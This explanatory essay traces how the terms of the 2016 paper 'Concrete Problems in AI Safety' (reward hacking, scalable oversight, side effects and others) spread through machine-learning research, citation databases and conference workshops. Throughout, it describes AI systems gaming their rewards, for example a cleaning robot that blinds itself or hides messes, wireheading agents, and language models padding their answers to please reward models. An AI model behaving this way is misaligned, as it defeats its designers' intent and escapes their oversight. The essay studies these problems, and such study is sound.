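# How the vocabulary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) spread through machine learning research

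## Which terms did the 2016 paper introduce, and what did they mean?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a research paper about accidents in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data or from trial and error. Its six authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, then at Google Brain (a Google research group), Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. They released it on 21 June 2016 and proposed five problems for other researchers to work on: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. Machine learning researchers still use all five names, but it is harder to say whether they use them with the meanings the six authors intended. The answer depends partly on what the words meant before 2016.

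Most of the evidence comes from conferences, because machine learning researchers publish there more than in journals. The three main general conferences, all annual, are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Full papers that pass peer review are presented in the main track and published in the proceedings. The conferences also host workshops, which usually last a day, cover one narrow topic, and accept shorter papers with lighter review. A term in a workshop title is evidence that a group of people cares about it, but its use in main-track papers is better evidence that the wider field has adopted it.

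### Accidents without superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. They set aside privacy, fairness, security and deliberate misuse as related topics.

Public argument about AI risk at the time focused heavily on superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any human, the subject of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. The paper's six authors wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so tended to produce imprecise speculation. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as "minor issues today",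 worth studying for the sake of future systems. MIT Technology Review's *Could machines become so intelligent and powerful they pose a threat* described the release as Google's attempt at a "middle way", at a time when some experts thought that talk of superintelligence was harming the field.

The long-term worry is still in the paper, in milder terms. Amodei and colleagues expected three trends to make accidents worse: the rise of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward; the move to more complex agents and environments; and growing autonomy. They write that a system that only makes recommendations to people, such as a speech system, can usually do limited harm, while a machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct. The paper also kept ties to the older debate through Christiano, whose work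 was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology.

### Five problems, sorted by fault

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. Training pushes a system towards a high score on an objective function, a formula that the designer writes down. In the first case, that formula is wrong, so even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. In the second, the designer knows the right objective but evaluating it often is impractical, so the system extrapolates from a few samples. In the third, the objective is right but the system learns badly because it has too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too simple for the job. The paper illustrates each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

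| Problem | The fault | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective: the formula covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective: an easy trick earns a high score and defeats the designer's intent | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| Scalable oversight | Right objective, too expensive to evaluate often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can rarely ask whose things are whose |
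| Safe exploration | Right objective, harmful trials during learning | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Right objective, unfamiliar conditions in use | Apply office cleaning habits on a factory floor |

The paper's wording was not yet fully consistent. The abstract uses "scalable supervision" where the body uses "scalable oversight", and the section on distributional shift is titled "Robustness to Distributional Change".

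### Which words were new

Two of the five terms, safe exploration and distributional shift, already had large literatures. "Side effects" was an ordinary phrase for an idea that a few theorists already discussed as "low impact". Reward hacking and scalable oversight seem to be the new terms, although the ideas behind both were older.

Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their problems. The difficulty is that an agent that learns by trial must sometimes take actions it doesn't yet understand, and some of those break things. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues had already set out to define the problem under that name in *Safe exploration for reinforcement learning* (2008). They gave the agent a safety function, which rates how dangerous a state is, and a backup policy, which leads the system from a critical state back to a safe one. They tried the method on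 a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. A few years later, Moldovan and Abbeel offered three formulations of safety for exploring agents. The underlying problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast exact solution, so they proposed approximations. García and Fernández, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, tested their algorithm on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management.

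This literature used "safe" loosely, applying it to business management as well as helicopters. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which Amodei and colleagues recommend, García and Fernández (2015) trace methods back to 1972 and note that risk in this work "does not necessarily refer to physical issues". Often it means only that the reward varies. They reproduce a small example with two policies. Leaving aside a term that both share, the first earns 311 on average but can fall to 44, and the second earns 310 even in the worst case. The usual criterion, expected reward, picks the first. A worst-case criterion picks the second, although its average is one point lower. Nothing in the example could hurt anybody. García and Fernández define the whole field as learning where it matters "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", so a year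 before the 2016 paper appeared, the definition already covered both poor performance and danger.

Amodei and colleagues added an argument about scale. An engineer can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, and this works when the possible disasters are few and known. But nobody can list all the possible disasters for an agent that runs a power grid or a rescue operation. They also pointed out that researchers had not yet tested much of the risk-sensitive work with deep neural networks, the large learned models behind the recent progress.

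Distributional shift came from statistics. Write $p_0$ for the distribution of the training data and $p^*$ for the distribution the model meets in use, with $x$ for an input and $y$ for the right answer. Hidetoshi Shimodaira had treated one special case in 2000 as covariate shift, in which

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

so that only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a diagnostic model learns from young patients and then serves old ones. Under covariate shift a given set of symptoms still points to the same illness, and only the frequency of each set differs. A statistician can then correct for the change by giving each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, which counts the rare old patients in the training data more heavily. By 2009 a collected volume edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others had the title *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*.

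Amodei and colleagues accept importance weighting but consider it insufficient for safety. The weights have high, sometimes infinite, variance unless the training distribution $p_0$ and the test distribution $p^*$ are close. Worse, nobody can test the covariate shift assumption, because a deployed model receives inputs without correct labels. If the assumption is false, the system may fail silently. They therefore want a model that often performs well on new data and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or request human help.

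A model could meet the second requirement while getting nearly everything wrong on unfamiliar inputs, provided that it flagged every error. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" similarly notes that a method for estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data only has to report a large expected error when the new data look nothing like the old. For preventing accidents, the second requirement seems to me to demand only that a model report when it fails, which may be achievable where accuracy is not. Statisticians had mostly worked on the first requirement, which anyone who builds a classifier wants to meet whether or not they think about safety.

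The idea of side effects predates the 2016 paper. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves the steamroller in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed two constraints for planning programs. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent to make certain conditions false, even if a human directly orders it to. Under a "restore" constraint, the agent should clean up after itself unless its orders conflict with doing so. Both constraints are defined relative to the state of the world when the command is given. This worked because Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent caused change.

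Amodei and colleagues drop that assumption, which immediately creates a difficulty. If the designer subtracts a penalty $d(s_i, s_0)$ for the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state, the agent will resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. The designer could instead compare the future under the agent's policy with a better baseline, the future if the agent had stood still. This can also fail, since an agent that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive. Their other suggestions have similar problems. One is to penalise "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, but control of a button that cuts power to a million houses counts for only one bit.

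The nearest earlier work had much grander stakes. Amodei and colleagues credit an informal discussion of "low impact agents" to Stuart Armstrong, whose 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact* concerns a superintelligence that fills the universe with paper clips. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), a manuscript dated 2015, gives the general form of the proposal as

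$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They cap $u$ and leave $R$ uncapped, so that no success at the task can pay for a huge disruption. For the baseline they take the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To measure impact they suggest comparing the probabilities of millions or billions of unrelated facts in the two worlds, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. This is the same subtraction as in the 2016 paper. The difference is in the scenery: Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to stop a powerful AI from remaking the planet, and Amodei and colleagues wanted to save a vase, at least as a first experiment.

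Reward hacking has a comparable history. Philosophers and theorists had written for years about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the mechanism that measures its reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions until everything looks rewarding. Amodei and colleagues present reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. They list six sources, including wireheading itself, partial observation (the robot closes its eyes), Goodhart's law (a robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain) and feedback loops (an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still). The term therefore covers both an agent that seizes its own reward channel and a badly tuned advertising system, for which they expect "only a temporary loss of revenue".

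*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites nobody for the phrase "reward hacking", but later papers cite it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) credits it jointly with a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and others, which called the effect "reward corruption". *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites it for the statement that researchers have recognised reward hacking as a practical safety problem for a decade. Neither citation rules out earlier use of the phrase in a talk or on a forum, but these researchers at least found it in the 2016 paper. Researchers continued to disagree about how reward hacking relates to older terms. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking that needs different solutions, while *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) prefers "reward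 tampering" for interference with the reward process and excludes cases where an agent only exploits a badly written reward.

The last of the five terms, scalable oversight, was the least familiar in 2016, and the paper cites no earlier use of it. A designer's true objective may be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can run that check for every training example, so training relies on easily measured proxies such as visible dirt on the floor, which a robot can satisfy by hiding the mess. The paper's main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions and must learn which proxies predict it. Much of this came from an informal essay by one of the paper's authors. The other tools it suggests already existed, including a hierarchical method from 1993 in which a top-level agent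 delegates tasks to sub-agents.

### Telling a safety meaning from a reliability meaning

A researcher who uses one of these terms in its safety meaning is referring to a way that harmful accidents could happen, with concern for more autonomous or more capable systems. In its reliability meaning, the term refers to a performance failure of a current model, usually one that the researcher measures on a benchmark (a fixed public test). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both meanings when it describes reward hacking as "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue". Its examples include a drone that drains its battery dangerously to earn reward for coverage, and so might fall on someone, and a language model that has learned to write annoyingly long answers because its reward model favours length.

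Three questions help classify a paper. They form a provisional test that isn't established in the literature, and careful readers could disagree about a given case.

1. Does the paper name a harm? A wrong label is not one; a collision is.
2. Does it consider systems more autonomous or more capable than the one it tests?
3. Does its metric track the harm, so that a better score would mean fewer or milder accidents?

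The third deserves the most weight, since an author can satisfy the first two with a sentence in the introduction. Here is an invented abstract of a common type:

> Image classifiers fail under distributional shift, which limits their use in safety-critical settings such as autonomous driving. We introduce a score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. On a classifier for ten kinds of everyday object, our score separates familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 96.1, compared with 93.4 for the best earlier method.

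"Out-of-distribution" inputs come from outside the training distribution, and AUROC, expressed here as a percentage, is the chance that the detector ranks a random outside picture as stranger than a random familiar one. The answer to the first question is only partly yes, because the abstract mentions a dangerous setting but doesn't describe what would go wrong there. The second is doubtful, because a self-driving car is more autonomous than a picture classifier but plays no part in the work. The answer to the third is no. House numbers are easy to tell from everyday objects, and a detector that does this well may still miss a pedestrian in unusual clothing. The score also doesn't show what the car should do after an alarm, or how many alarms a driver would tolerate. The abstract therefore uses the reliability meaning, introduced by a sentence about safety. All three answers would be yes,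 even with the same score, if the researchers had put the detector in a simulated car that brakes on an alarm, and had counted collisions and needless stops as they reduced human supervision.

The test gives an awkward result for the 2016 paper too. As a whole, the paper easily passes on the first two questions. In the chapter on distributional shift, the authors warn of confident misdiagnoses and of an autonomous agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly perceives a shortage. But they open the same chapter with a speech recogniser, a kind of system whose potential for harm they had earlier described as relatively limited. Having learned from clean recordings, it does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes, which some of the authors had seen in their own work. They end the chapter by proposing an experiment on this problem, in which researchers would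 train a speech system on a standard dataset and make its stated confidence match its actual accuracy on noisy and accented speech.

A researcher could run that experiment exactly as Amodei and colleagues proposed and publish a paper on calibration alone, without naming a harm or considering a stronger system. Their proposals for scalable oversight could lead to the same result. They suggest balancing a simulated pole with reward on only 10% of episodes, then trying Atari games, and say that success would help reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety". OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), describes the common aim as making sure that machine learning systems "operate as intended", which is also a fair description of reliability.

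## How often is the paper cited, by whom, and what did it cause?

By 2025, Google Scholar had counted 3,661 citations of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had about 28, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. The two figures come from different databases, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The citations show that the paper found readers, but not which meaning a citing author had in mind, because a researcher could carry out several of the paper's proposals without thinking about accidents.

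Other indexes give very different results. Scinapse's *Dario Amodei*, an author profile, lists 3,109 citations for the eight papers on which Amodei was lead author, fewer than Google Scholar counts for the 2016 paper alone. Rankless' *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 profile built on the open database OpenAlex, describes him as a scholar of cognitive neuroscience and molecular biology and lists fourteen of his works, most of them on neurons or mass spectrometry. The list omits the 2016 paper, so anyone using it to measure that paper's influence would find none. The same profile gives him 17,900 citations in total but only 1,100 "indexed" ones, which come from papers in the database that other papers have cited in turn.

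Most of the differences between citation counts have mundane causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was released as a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review, and Google's research site still lists it as one. An index that relies on journal and conference records can easily miss such a paper or credit it to the wrong person. Google Scholar also counts citations from other preprints, theses and reports, and much machine learning writing appears first as preprints. Its figure is therefore the most complete, but it also uses the loosest standard for what counts as a citation. It contains errors too. The compilers of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI (systems powerful enough to change society profoundly), collected Google Scholar counts with a software plug-in and found that it had matched the wrong paper in a couple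 of cases. The plug-in also couldn't retrieve the dates of citations, so its totals don't show whether interest in a paper came early or late.

The same compilers warn that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and they compare the most cited papers to the most discussed topics on Twitter. To know what the discussion was about, someone would have to read the sentences that cite the paper. Nobody seems to have published such a study for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A simple version would classify a citation as substantive if the citing work's argument depends on it, and as passing if an editor could delete it without loss.

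Three citing works show the range of citations, but they are a convenience sample and far too few to estimate a rate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* both cite the paper on reward hacking, but only in passing. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) discusses it substantively, as a landmark in the history of the field, but is a study of research trends rather than a work of machine learning. A random sample of about a hundred citing sentences would be enough to estimate the share of substantive citations to within ten percentage points.

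### Where the paper sits on a map of research

Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya did their study at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters according to who cites whom. Unlike a plain keyword search, this method finds papers that discuss the same subject in different words, as long as citations link them to the rest of the cluster.

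Toner and Acharya started from three summaries of safety research, one of them from the AI laboratory DeepMind, and chose three areas to look for. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers its objective from people instead of receiving a formula. They listed keywords for each area and kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They then read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and dropped those about other subjects, such as spelling correction or electronic health records, which left 13. Finally, they judged random samples of titles and abstracts, sized to give a margin of error of ten percentage points, and discarded clusters where under 40% of the papers looked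 relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Most cited works | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Two papers of 2014 and 2015 on adversarial examples | Almost nothing before 2014, slow growth from about 2015, fast from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | A 2014 paper on visualising image networks | Rapid in the second half of the 2010s |
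| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | A 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations | Substantial but steadier, with more papers in earlier years |

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a vision system reads as a speed limit sign. One cluster almost entirely about adversarial examples contains 4,406 papers, more than 70% of the robustness total.

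When Toner and Acharya applied the half-AI rule without any safety condition, they found nearly 2,000 clusters with more than 1.9 million papers, and concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. The figure is about 0.8%. Their samples suggest that some papers in the eight clusters are irrelevant, and allowing for those lowers it to roughly two thirds of one per cent. That correction is uncertain because the brief gives two different relevance estimates for each of two reward learning clusters (81% and 56% for the larger one). Toner and Acharya call the exercise an "initial, exploratory look".

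"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was in a ninth cluster rather than any of the eight. Toner and Acharya describe this cluster in an appendix and call it a "grab bag" of work on AI futures. It combines philosophical writing on AI risk, superintelligence and the singularity with a small amount of technical safety research. They judged 41% of its 1,268 papers relevant to safety, and it did not meet the rule that half the papers must be about AI. Within the cluster, the 2016 paper was the second most cited publication, far behind *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular 2005 book in which Ray Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within decades. *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were just behind the paper.

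*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* took care to avoid superintelligence, and Toner and Acharya describe it as written "by AI researchers for AI researchers", yet the works closest to it by citations were books for the general public. This suggests that people who wrote about AI risk as a subject cited the paper heavily, while the large technical literature on robustness developed around other works. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2015 paper in the table, already had more than 6,000 citations when the brief appeared in early 2022. Three years later, the 2016 paper had little more than half as many.

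The placement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the map puts each paper in a single cluster, a paper with readers in many fields ends up where its links are densest, and the map doesn't show its other readers. Technical work on side effects or reward hacking was also too scarce at the time to form its own cluster, so any such papers may have landed in the same mixed cluster. CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters, and the old clusters now have only approximate successors. Toner and Acharya think that many authors cite Moravec's book only for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than abstract thought. Authors may likewise cite the 2016 paper for a single memorable term.

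### Words with too many meanings

Toner and Acharya's count of 15,197 safety papers can't measure how far the 2016 vocabulary spread, because they searched for almost none of it. Of the five terms, only "safe exploration" appears on their keyword list. The list has "scalable supervision", the variant from the 2016 abstract, instead of "scalable oversight", and "wireheading" and "specification gaming" (a near-synonym of reward hacking) instead of "reward hacking". It has nothing on side effects.

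DeepMind's description of robustness research lists three sources of trouble: distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. Toner and Acharya turned the last two into keywords but left out distributional shift because it is "used across many areas of machine learning". Two specialists looking for safety research thus judged that the term did not help them find it. The term came from statistics, so its broad use does not show that safety researchers lost control of it. But a paper that mentions distributional shift is hardly more likely than another to be about accidents.

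A keyword search for "side effects" would also return medical papers. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from August 2026, reports nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI and medicine from 2019 to 2024, about 10% of all AI research. If only one in a hundred of those mentioned the side effects of a drug, the search would return about 2,000 papers unrelated to AI safety. "Reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" are rarely used outside AI, so searches for them would return few unrelated papers, but they could miss work that describes the same ideas under other names. A raw keyword count would therefore exaggerate the spread of the borrowed terms and understate interest in the ideas behind the new ones.

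Reading the papers helps only if readers agree on what counts as AI safety. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the field has no authoritative journal and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the term had recently widened from existential risk to include issues such as bias, and that the Georgetown researchers used the wider sense for their count. ETO trained a machine learning model to identify relevant articles, and acknowledges that the model makes mistakes. ETO published the first results in *The state of global AI safety research* in April 2024 and has updated them since. For the newest period, the country table in ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles for the United States, a 21% share, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

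| Count | What it includes | Years | Papers | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | Work by safety organisations, written because of transformative AI | 2016–2020 | About 360 | Not estimated |
| Toner and Acharya | Eight citation clusters in three areas | Up to 2021 | 15,197 | Under 1% |
| ETO, first edition | Anything close to AI safety, broadly defined | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 2% |
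| ETO, second edition | The same | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 2% |
| ETO, latest data | The same | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (arithmetic) | About 3% (arithmetic) |

The largest count is more than 150 times the smallest, and differences in dates explain only a little of that gap, although researchers who classified papers at the three main conferences found higher shares for recent years. Adversarial examples show how much the count depends on the definition. Toner and Acharya judged 96% of the papers in their large adversarial cluster relevant to safety. The database's compilers exclude work on adversarial examples as a rule, because they think it is motivated by concern about near-term safety and about making models more capable. Both judgements are defensible, since Toner and Acharya asked what a paper was about and the compilers asked why somebody wrote it. Only the second question helps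 determine whether a term kept its safety meaning, and it is much harder to answer from a title and an abstract.

### Did the paper cause the growth?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can explain little of the rapid growth in work on safety topics after 2016, because that growth began before the paper appeared. Robustness research and AI safety research as a whole both started to grow around 2015, and the two founding works on adversarial examples date from 2014 and 2015. The robustness clusters did rise sharply around 2017, about when a paper from June 2016 would begin to influence publications. But a quantity that doubles every year seems to rise suddenly whenever it becomes large enough to see on a chart, so the later growth needs no separate explanation.

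Comparing the three areas further weakens the case that the paper caused their growth. Adversarial examples, which belong mostly to the security questions that Amodei and colleagues set aside, grew the most. Interpretability, which is not one of the five problems, also grew rapidly in the same years. Reward learning, the area closest to scalable oversight, grew the least. If the paper had driven the growth, the order should have been roughly the reverse.

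The comparison has flaws. Most of the reward learning clusters consist of robotics research, much of which aims to make robots respond better to individual users, so a response to the 2016 paper could be hidden in them. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may also have stimulated interpretability research in Europe, because some lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Still, the curves can be explained without the paper. Even the AI futures cluster, where the paper's citations were concentrated, had grown steadily since 2010.

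A proper test would follow the terms themselves. Let $s_T$ be the share of machine learning papers that use one of the 2016 terms, and $s_C$ the share that use a control term, one that the paper did not promote but that was exposed to the same general growth. Then

$$D = \frac{s_T(\text{after}) / s_T(\text{before})}{s_C(\text{after}) / s_C(\text{before})}$$

compares the two rates of growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "safe exploration" rose from 10 papers in every 10,000 to 60, while "interpretability" rose from 40 to 200. The first grew sixfold and the second fivefold, so $D$ is 1.2, and at most a fifth more growth than expected remains for the paper to explain. A value near 1 would mean that the term rose with the tide. Before drawing any conclusion from a high value, the analyst would need to check that the two terms had moved together before 2016.

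This fails for the terms that seem to be new. Their share before 2016 was close to zero, so $D$ becomes very large whether or not the paper had any effect. Synonyms are better controls for those terms. If "reward hacking" became more common relative to "specification gaming", "reward tampering" and "wireheading", while all four together grew no faster than the rest of the field, then the 2016 paper changed what people call the problem without changing how many people work on it. If the whole group grew faster than the field, something, not necessarily the paper, raised interest in the problem itself. Nobody seems to have published such a term-by-term count.

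Until somebody does, the deep learning boom is the simplest rival explanation. Deep networks began to beat other methods in the early 2010s, and the many people who started using them discovered that they were opaque and easy to fool. That would increase work on robustness and interpretability together, while work on robot learning continued to grow more slowly. Toner and Acharya found this pattern and offer the same explanation for the contrast.

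Self-driving cars gave companies a commercial reason to care about unusual inputs. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, the engineering firm Robert Bosch had authors on 93 AI safety articles, more than the chip-maker Nvidia, and Bosch is also one of the most prolific corporate publishers on autonomous systems. These figures start too late to show what began the growth in 2015, but they suggest that some of the work included in the broad counts of AI safety comes from car-makers and their suppliers, who would have studied the failures of vision systems even if "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had never been published. The terms can still have their safety meaning in this work, since a collision is a harm.

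Funding is a rival explanation that is harder to separate from the paper's influence, because funders were close to the paper from the start. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended the paper in the week of its release as a guide to the research it would be "most excited to fund", and disclosed that four of the six authors were its friends and technical advisors. The Future of Life Institute supported both Christiano and Steinhardt. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) records a recommended grant of $88,050 for a summer programme intended to make the next generation of AI researchers more safety-conscious. Open Philanthropy's post is consistent with two explanations. Funding of this kind could have produced both the paper and the research that followed, in which case the paper deserves little credit. Or funders could have used the paper to decide what to support,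 in which case their grants are part of its effect.

Interpretability can serve as a control. Toner and Acharya derived their areas, including interpretability, from three documents, one of which was Open Philanthropy's list of topics for its AI fellowship. Comparing the 2016 terms with "interpretability" therefore removes part of the funders' influence as well as the general boom. It may also remove some of the paper's own effect, since a paper that made safety respectable would have helped interpretability too.

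It is also hard to tell how much the paper influenced its authors' own later work. On the day of release, OpenAI reported that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. This is the earliest sign of uptake, but one of the authors worked at OpenAI, and the work had evidently begun before the paper was public. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for training agents from human judgements, a direct attempt at the oversight problem, but they might well have done so without having written the paper.

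How much credit "Concrete Problems" should get if similar work would have happened anyway depends partly on the standard applied, and one of its authors has disputed such a standard in public. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* excludes any paper that researchers would probably have written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. A reader named Jacob objected in the comments below the compilers' post. He is evidently Steinhardt, since he mentions his joint work with Aditi Raghunathan. He said the rule excluded important papers on robustness and on verification (mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly within certain limits) but let in very similar papers from DeepMind. One of the compilers replied that the work Steinhardt had in mind would exist even without concern for transformative AI, and offered to drop most of the DeepMind papers too.

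Steinhardt disagreed. He granted that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require that a paper be that hard to replace. He said most of the database's papers from DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley would fail the same test. He also thought that verification had become a busy academic subject because two early papers, one of which he co-wrote, showed promising ways forward. The compiler did not dispute the principle, but replied that as a layman he could not tell from the abstracts which papers had opened a field, and that the database was a side project.

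The compilers also did not want to exclude papers merely for not mentioning transformative AI, because some researchers work at institutions where mentioning it would seem "too weird". If so, some people had the safety concern without using the vocabulary, and searching by citation or keyword will not find them.

Steinhardt's three years would be detectable in the data. If the paper only brought forward work that was coming anyway, its terms would lead their controls for a few years after 2016, and the lead would then shrink as the controls caught up. The lead would persist if the paper had created lasting interest.

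## How did the terms reach workshops at NeurIPS and ICML?

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five others, was already organising a workshop on much of the same subject when the paper appeared. The workshop took place at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, two days after the paper's release. It was called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", with no mention of safety in the title. Later editions under the same title brought some of the paper's terms to both NeurIPS and ICML.

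### Who decides what a workshop is about

Workshops involve two rounds of selection. The conference first chooses among proposed topics, and ICML (2019) thanked a committee of nineteen researchers for doing this. The organisers of each successful proposal then choose the papers, mostly by their own loose rules. The organisers of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* (2019), for example, asked for abstracts of up to four pages, let reviewers see the authors' names, allowed authors to submit the same work elsewhere and published no formal proceedings.

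New subjects get into workshops early because the committee judges a topic, often before the papers are written. Main-track reviewers judge finished results, and in 2016 there were few on side effects or reward hacking. Conferences also ask for unsettled subjects. ICML (2016) advertised its workshops as a place for "emerging and futuristic research topics", and NIPS (2017) encouraged organisers to take up controversial issues and open problems. NeurIPS (2021) hoped that workshops would help people with common interests form communities.

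NeurIPS asked for workshop topics relevant to "an appreciable fraction" of its community. If ICML's committee applied a similar standard in 2016, anyone proposing a workshop on accidents had a reason to describe it in terms statisticians and security researchers already used.

### The same organiser before and after the paper

Workshop proposals for ICML 2016 were due on 12 February. Steinhardt (2016) invited submissions in *CfP*, a call for papers dated 5 April, eleven weeks before the release of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The call contains several of the paper's ideas but none of its five terms. Steinhardt and his five co-organisers asked how a system could identify bad inputs and respond conservatively, how an agent should act in a radically new context when it is unsure of its objective, and how people could monitor large systems closely enough to intervene. The first two questions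 concern what the paper would call distributional shift, and the third is close to scalable oversight. Two of the co-organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its concern about superintelligence.

Steinhardt also organised the next two editions, which allows a rough comparison of the series before and after the paper. In September 2016, his call for papers (*CfP*) for the December edition at NIPS added headings on awareness (whether a system recognises its own limits) and value learning (how it can learn what people want). It still used none of the five terms, although the abstract in NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists distributional shift among the things a system should withstand.

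By the third edition, in August 2017, reward hacking had its own heading. In the call from ICML (2017), the organisers define it as a system getting high reward in a way its designer did not intend, evidently because they didn't expect every reader to know the phrase. The definition does not require harm, so it covers a program that exploits a bug in a video game. The shorter abstract in ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* keeps distributional shift but omits reward hacking.

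The timing suggests that this series got the phrase "reward hacking" from the 2016 paper. This is weak evidence of spread, because Steinhardt, who most likely brought the phrase, had helped write the paper. He co-organised at least five workshops on these subjects between 2016 and 2022. None of the paper's other five authors helped organise those workshops or the related ones discussed below.

The word "reliable" was also there from the start. Steinhardt and his co-organisers wanted the NIPS workshop to strengthen "the field of reliability engineering for machine learning systems". But they were especially interested in systems that become more autonomous and complex, at a scale where people can no longer monitor them, which is a safety concern by the second of the three questions set out earlier. One of the sponsors, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, described the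 same event in terms of safety. In *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the centre counts 29 papers "in AI safety" and explains that such workshops embed safety in the wider field. The reliability language in this series was older than the 2016 paper, so it can't be a later dilution of the paper's vocabulary. The organisers may have chosen it to attract researchers who would have avoided a workshop on AI risk.

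In December 2017 Steinhardt and four others organised a successor workshop at NIPS with a less cautious title, "Aligned Artificial Intelligence". The Future of Life Institute's conference report, *Deep Safety* (2017), describes it as a "more long-term-focused version" of the earlier series. The workshop's abstract mentions agents that "hack" their reward function, "meaningful oversight" and robustness to distributional shift. These are versions of three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems", but the umbrella term is now value alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its users and society want.

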